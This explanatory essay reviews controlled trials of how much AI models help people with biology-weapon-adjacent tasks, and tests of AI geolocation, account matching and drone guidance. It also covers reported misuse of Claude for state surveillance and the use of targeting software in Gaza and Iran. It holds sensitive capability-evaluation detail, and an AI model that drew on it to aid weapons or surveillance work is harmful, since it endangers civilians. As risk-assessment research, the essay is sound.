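Forecasts about AI-made pathogens and AI-assisted targeting are partly guesses about things researchers could measure. Researchers have run controlled trials of how much AI helps people with biology, with mixed results. No comparable trial of targeting software seems to be public, although armies have used such software in several recent wars.

### How an uplift trial works

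In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly give some of them an AI model as well as the internet, while the rest have only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and experts who don't know who had the model score the results. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in scores probably comes from the model rather than from talent or motivation.

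In the best-known early trials, people wrote plans or answered questions rather than doing laboratory work. In a 2024 study, RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts judged the two sets of plans about equally viable (p = 0.64) and that the models dated from the summer of 2023. In another 2024 study, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

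These studies were weak evidence even at the time, because a comparison of 15 teams can detect only a very large effect. They provide almost no evidence about 2026 models.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus.

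Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio is therefore:

U = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% ≈ 0.79

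The AI group succeeded slightly less often, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If one more person in the AI group had finished, the two rates would have been almost equal.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it does little to rule out a smaller one.

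Other measures favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that staff tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

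Participants who had AI thought it less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Wrong advice and inexperienced hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and a chatbot can't easily pass on. Another is that the chatbots gave bad advice. Which explanation is right matters for policy, because better models would fix bad advice much sooner than they would teach people practical laboratory skills.

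In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then assemble them by hand. According to the original coding, 56 people requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded. Lack of manual skill seemed to have stopped most of them.

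But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. The success rate of people who reached the manual stage with a workable approach was therefore about twice as high as it had seemed:

Original coding: 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%

Corrected coding: 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others might have failed in the lab anyway. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, so a new trial could find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* and warn against relying on inexperience as a defence. That seems a sensible policy, but more than nine in ten of Active Site's novices failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI, even though somebody else had stocked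 the laboratory for them.

A trial of computer-based tasks shows how much the type of work matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that the experts tried. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices sometimes got less out of the models than they could have.

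Both trials used models from roughly the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why AI helped so much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. But Zhang and colleagues' groups were small, and a few participants recognised questions that were available online.

### Newer models and company assessments

Companies have since tested newer models, mostly on written plans. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a study of more than 500 people with limited scientific training, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants planned an imaginary attack with or without help from an unreleased model, and some later used it to revise their plans. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale,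 and appeared in both new and revised plans.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. Biology, which had 139 participants, showed the least uplift of the four. This is a problem for developers who treat biology as the main test of a model's danger, although a radiological device would probably kill far fewer people than an epidemic. Gupta and colleagues report that the model passed a repeat of the test after Amazon added safeguards. Their strict standard guards against false alarms but could also miss a modest gain.

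In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and graders looked for 18 errors that would each make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average and did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. None of them produced complete instructions. Two older models were also tested with ten people each, who averaged 6.6 errors with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Models don't usually get worse with each release, so the higher average for Opus 4.6 probably reflects small groups and different conditions.

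Two months later Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5. Five teams of three tried to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise about protecting crops from disease, three generalist biologists and three experts in the subject each worked with an AI specialist. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three experts' teams. If that result holds up, a model can replace some specialist knowledge, at least on paper. But there were only six teams, and none worked without AI for comparison.

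Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial, in which 20 people had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Most scored zero. Comparing the two models is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam adds to an existing danger. But Reflection also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, and the trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't properly measure this. The low scores are some reassurance, though the marking may have been too strict to detect partial help.

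| Study | Participants | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Summer 2023 | Attack plan | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 biologists and students | GPT-4 | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mid-2025 | Computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
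| Gupta and colleagues | 139 for biology | Unreleased model | Attack plan | No material uplift in biology |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists in the latest groups | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Laboratory instructions | Better with Mythos Preview, none complete |
| Reflection | 20 novices | Beam and Kimi K3 | Reconstruction plan | Most scored zero, no internet-only group |

According to a review by the outside group MCNAIR, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. No published laboratory trial has shown such an effect. The company is acting on a risk it can't rule out, which is reasonable when the available trials are small or out of date. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to run larger trials with human participants and to let outsiders assess the risk independently.

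### From a test score to an attack

Models do best on the tests that are furthest from an attack. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that an early version of GPT-5.5 beat every expert score on its knowledge tests, but the results on practical computer tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the next model beat all earlier ones on three of four knowledge tests. Besides knowledge, an attacker would need a workable plan and success in the laboratory. They would also have to do everything that Hong and colleagues left out, including getting materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into a single project, and they would have to release the pathogen without getting caught.

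Small gains can add up over a sequence like this. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. AI raises that to 60%, an uplift ratio of only 1.2 per step. For the whole project:

Without AI: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1%

With AI: 0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%

The ratio for the project is about 2.5. But suppose AI doesn't help with the fifth step, and only 1% of people manage it. AI then doubles the chance of finishing, from about 0.06% to 0.13%, but almost everyone still fails. A trial that measures one step can't distinguish between these cases.

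Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training could gain more than novices, because they would probably ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. They start closer to success, so a smaller gain might be enough.

### Tests of surveillance and targeting

In September 2026 Anthropic published detailed tests of AI models on skills that armies and intelligence agencies use to find and attack people. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) covers locating people from photographs and posts, matching their accounts across platforms, and writing software to guide a simulated drone. Anthropic had no threshold for military targeting, but it could evidently measure some of the skills involved.

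In the photograph test, models had to work out where 6,000 pictures were taken, without searching the internet. Anthropic compared their results with those of people who play GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a street scene. In the drone test, models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, under nine sets of conditions.

| Model or players | Median error in locating photographs | Simulated drone flights that hit the vehicle |
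|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 10% |
| Top GeoGuessr players | 151 km | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 1.6% |

The two Mythos models had much smaller errors than the best human players, but the comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene. An error of 37 km is far too large to target an air strike, although Mythos Preview placed nearly a quarter of the photographs within one kilometre.

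In the drone tests, Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80% of flights, but no model coped reliably with camouflage, decoys or a vehicle taking evasive action. Anthropic considers these results a minimum, because the models worked without the internet or human help. It also notes that a simulation can't replace tests with real equipment.

A test using old, anonymised Twitter posts is more worrying for ordinary people. For 135 of 1,697 users (8%), at least one of six models placed the user within a kilometre of their estimated home. Most of the 135 had mentioned an identifiable place, such as a university building, but Anthropic attributes 23 of the matches mainly to luck.

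For the account-matching test, Anthropic had a model invent the social media posts of two fictional protest movements. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a typical set, while an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read it. The invented posts were sometimes repetitive and unnatural, so the scores may not apply to real people.

The scoring also hides the mistake that matters most to civilians. Anthropic used F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of the model's matches that are correct) with recall (the share of true matches that it finds):

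F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 score of 0.72, the same as a model with 60% precision and 90% recall. But one in ten of the first model's matches is wrong, compared with four in ten of the second's. An army that used the second model would link many more innocent people to a suspect's account.

Software that shows good precision in a test can still be wrong about most of the people it flags in the field. Suppose 100 of 10,000 men in a district are fighters, and the software correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,900. It would wrongly flag 495 men, about 85% of everyone on its list. The same software would look far more accurate in a test where half the cases were fighters.

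Anthropic did not measure uplift in any of these tests, because it did not compare analysts' or engineers' work with and without a model. The company presents the tests mainly as evidence about hostile users, but a skill that helps a foreign government find a dissident would also help a military customer find a suspect.

### Misuse that Anthropic detected

A companion report (Anthropic, 2026) describes operations using Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include surveillance, biological misuse and conventional weapons. With one exception, the people involved did not use Anthropic's strongest classes of model, so misuse did not require the abilities that the tests found in Mythos.

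Governments were among the users. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile phone companies and compiles files on people. In China, a religious affairs intelligence office replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. Governments also used Claude to choose whom to watch. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that other users worked on software for missiles, armed drones and targeting systems.

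The biological cases look different from the usual threat model. All five involved scientists whose research could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The cases suggest that trials with novices leave out an important group, but they aren't evidence of five weapons programmes, because biologists often do research that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

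This is good evidence that state surveillance with a commercial chatbot already happens, but it can't show how common it is, because Anthropic chose the cases. The company said they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Anthropic also sees only its own customers, so it would miss anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Nor would it flag a customer whose surveillance it had approved.

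### Gaza and Iran

The most detailed public accounts of targeting software in war come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, citing six officers, reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call that the targeting program Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said Lavender had been wrong in about 10% of a manually checked sample.

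If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This figure is not a count of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list, and strikes on people who were correctly identified also killed their families and neighbours.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must check each target independently. Part of this dispute may be about wording, because a database that ranks people for analysts to check and a system that flags suspects could be the same software. The officers' accounts of 20-second checks contradict the official description more directly. Similar accounts from six people are hard to dismiss, but outsiders can't inspect the software, the sample or the strike records.

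Less is public about the American system. The March 2026 podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) covers the US campaign against Iran. In it, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on the Pentagon's Maven programme, says US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and around 6,000 within ten days. She says Claude sped up the work that leads to a decision but did not pick out the targets from images.

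Those numbers show how fast the campaign was, but not how much of the speed came from AI. Armies prepare target lists years in advance, and some of the first day's strikes would probably have happened without Maven. The numbers also don't include civilian deaths. Jon Bateman, the podcast's host and a former Pentagon official, says AI gave Israel more targets in Gaza than its military could responsibly process, though this is his informed judgement rather than a measurement.

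### Why deaths are hard to attribute

When a strike kills a family after software flagged the father, the software may have misread his phone records. It may also have identified him correctly, and a commander then accepted the family's deaths or chose to attack him at home. Abraham's sources said that officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The military replied that it assesses each strike individually. If the sources were right, even a perfectly accurate target list would have led to many civilian deaths.

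Investigators would also have to know what the army would have done without the software. The number of deaths it adds depends on how many strikes it makes possible as well as on how accurate they are:

Added deaths = (strikes × civilian deaths per strike, with software) − (strikes × civilian deaths per strike, without software)

In an invented war, an army with the software carries out 1,000 strikes that kill two civilians each. Without it, the army would have managed only 400 strikes, but would have made more mistakes and killed three civilians each time:

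(1,000 × 2) − (400 × 3) = 2,000 − 1,200 = 800

In this calculation, the software makes each strike safer but adds 800 deaths by increasing the number of strikes. The Belfer Center's hope that AI will reduce misidentification and Human Rights Watch's fear of greater speed and scale could therefore both come true in the same war. Defenders of the software might answer that more strikes could end the war sooner, saving lives that the calculation leaves out.

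Secrecy makes every part of the calculation harder. Outside investigators can often establish who died, and sometimes which weapon killed them, but they can't tell whether software suggested the target, what the software got wrong or how long the officer looked at the target.

### What the two kinds of evidence can show

Researchers know much more about how AI affects a novice's work than about whether anyone will use it to cause an epidemic. By contrast, people have already died in strikes supported by targeting software, but nobody outside the armies can compare those strikes with what would have happened without the software.

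| Evidence | What it could establish | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory uplift trial | Whether a given model helps a given group with a given task | Whether anyone will attempt an attack, or how many people would die |
| Capability test | What a model can do alone, and whether newer models do better | Whether people do more harm with it than without it |
| Company misuse report | That some people have tried a particular use | How common it is, or what happens on other companies' models |
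| Officers' accounts | How an army used its software, and where checks were weak | How often the same thing happened across a war |
| Counts of strikes and deaths | The scale and speed of a campaign | How many deaths the software added or prevented |

The absence of AI-assisted biological attacks is only weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT has been available for about four years. If the chance of an attack were 50% a year, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of seeing none in four years. If it were 1% a year, the chance of seeing none would be about 96%. This record is enough to rule out a very high risk, but not to distinguish a 1% annual risk from a break-even figure such as 0.04%.

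Deaths in Gaza show that AI-supported strikes kill civilians, but they don't show that the AI made matters worse. The lack of a published controlled trial isn't evidence that it didn't, either, because the armies that could run one have chosen not to publish any.

### Studies that researchers could run

Repeating Active Site's trial with current models is the obvious next step for biology. METR (2026), in lessons from the trial by one of its researchers, puts the cost at $1.9 million and says that finding skilled staff was harder than finding money. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so METR proposes a new trial about every six months, alongside faster tests of each model.

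The first trial gives researchers a baseline. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, they would need about 80 people per group, close to the size of the original trial, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group. METR expects studies of experts working on new weapons to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and the research itself could be dangerous. No ethical trial could include the release of a pathogen, so estimates of that step will always depend on judgement.

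Researchers could also run uplift trials of targeting software. An army could take old cases in which it now knows who was a fighter, randomly give some officers the software's recommendations, and have the others work from the raw intelligence. Researchers would count how many civilians each group approved for attack and how long each decision took. To detect an increase in wrongful approvals from 10% to 15%, they would need about 680 civilian cases in each group, and more if each officer judged many of them. Officers could probably judge dozens of cases in a day, so the trial might cost far less than eight weeks in a laboratory.

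An exercise like that would not reproduce the fear and exhaustion of a real war, but strike records could provide some of the missing evidence. If an army gave the software to some units before others, analysts could compare how the number of strikes and civilian deaths changed in each group. The comparison would be fair only if the units were fighting in similar places, but commanders tend to send new tools where the fighting is worst. Independent inspectors could also check a random sample of the people on a target list, including people the army never attacked.

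Researchers without security clearance could start by planting wrong recommendations in trials that use volunteers and invented intelligence files instead of a military exercise. They could measure how often people approve the errors as the time for each decision falls from ten minutes to 20 seconds. Students would be imperfect stand-ins for officers, as Active Site's undergraduates were for terrorists, but the results would give defence ministries a published error rate that they could dispute with their own figures.
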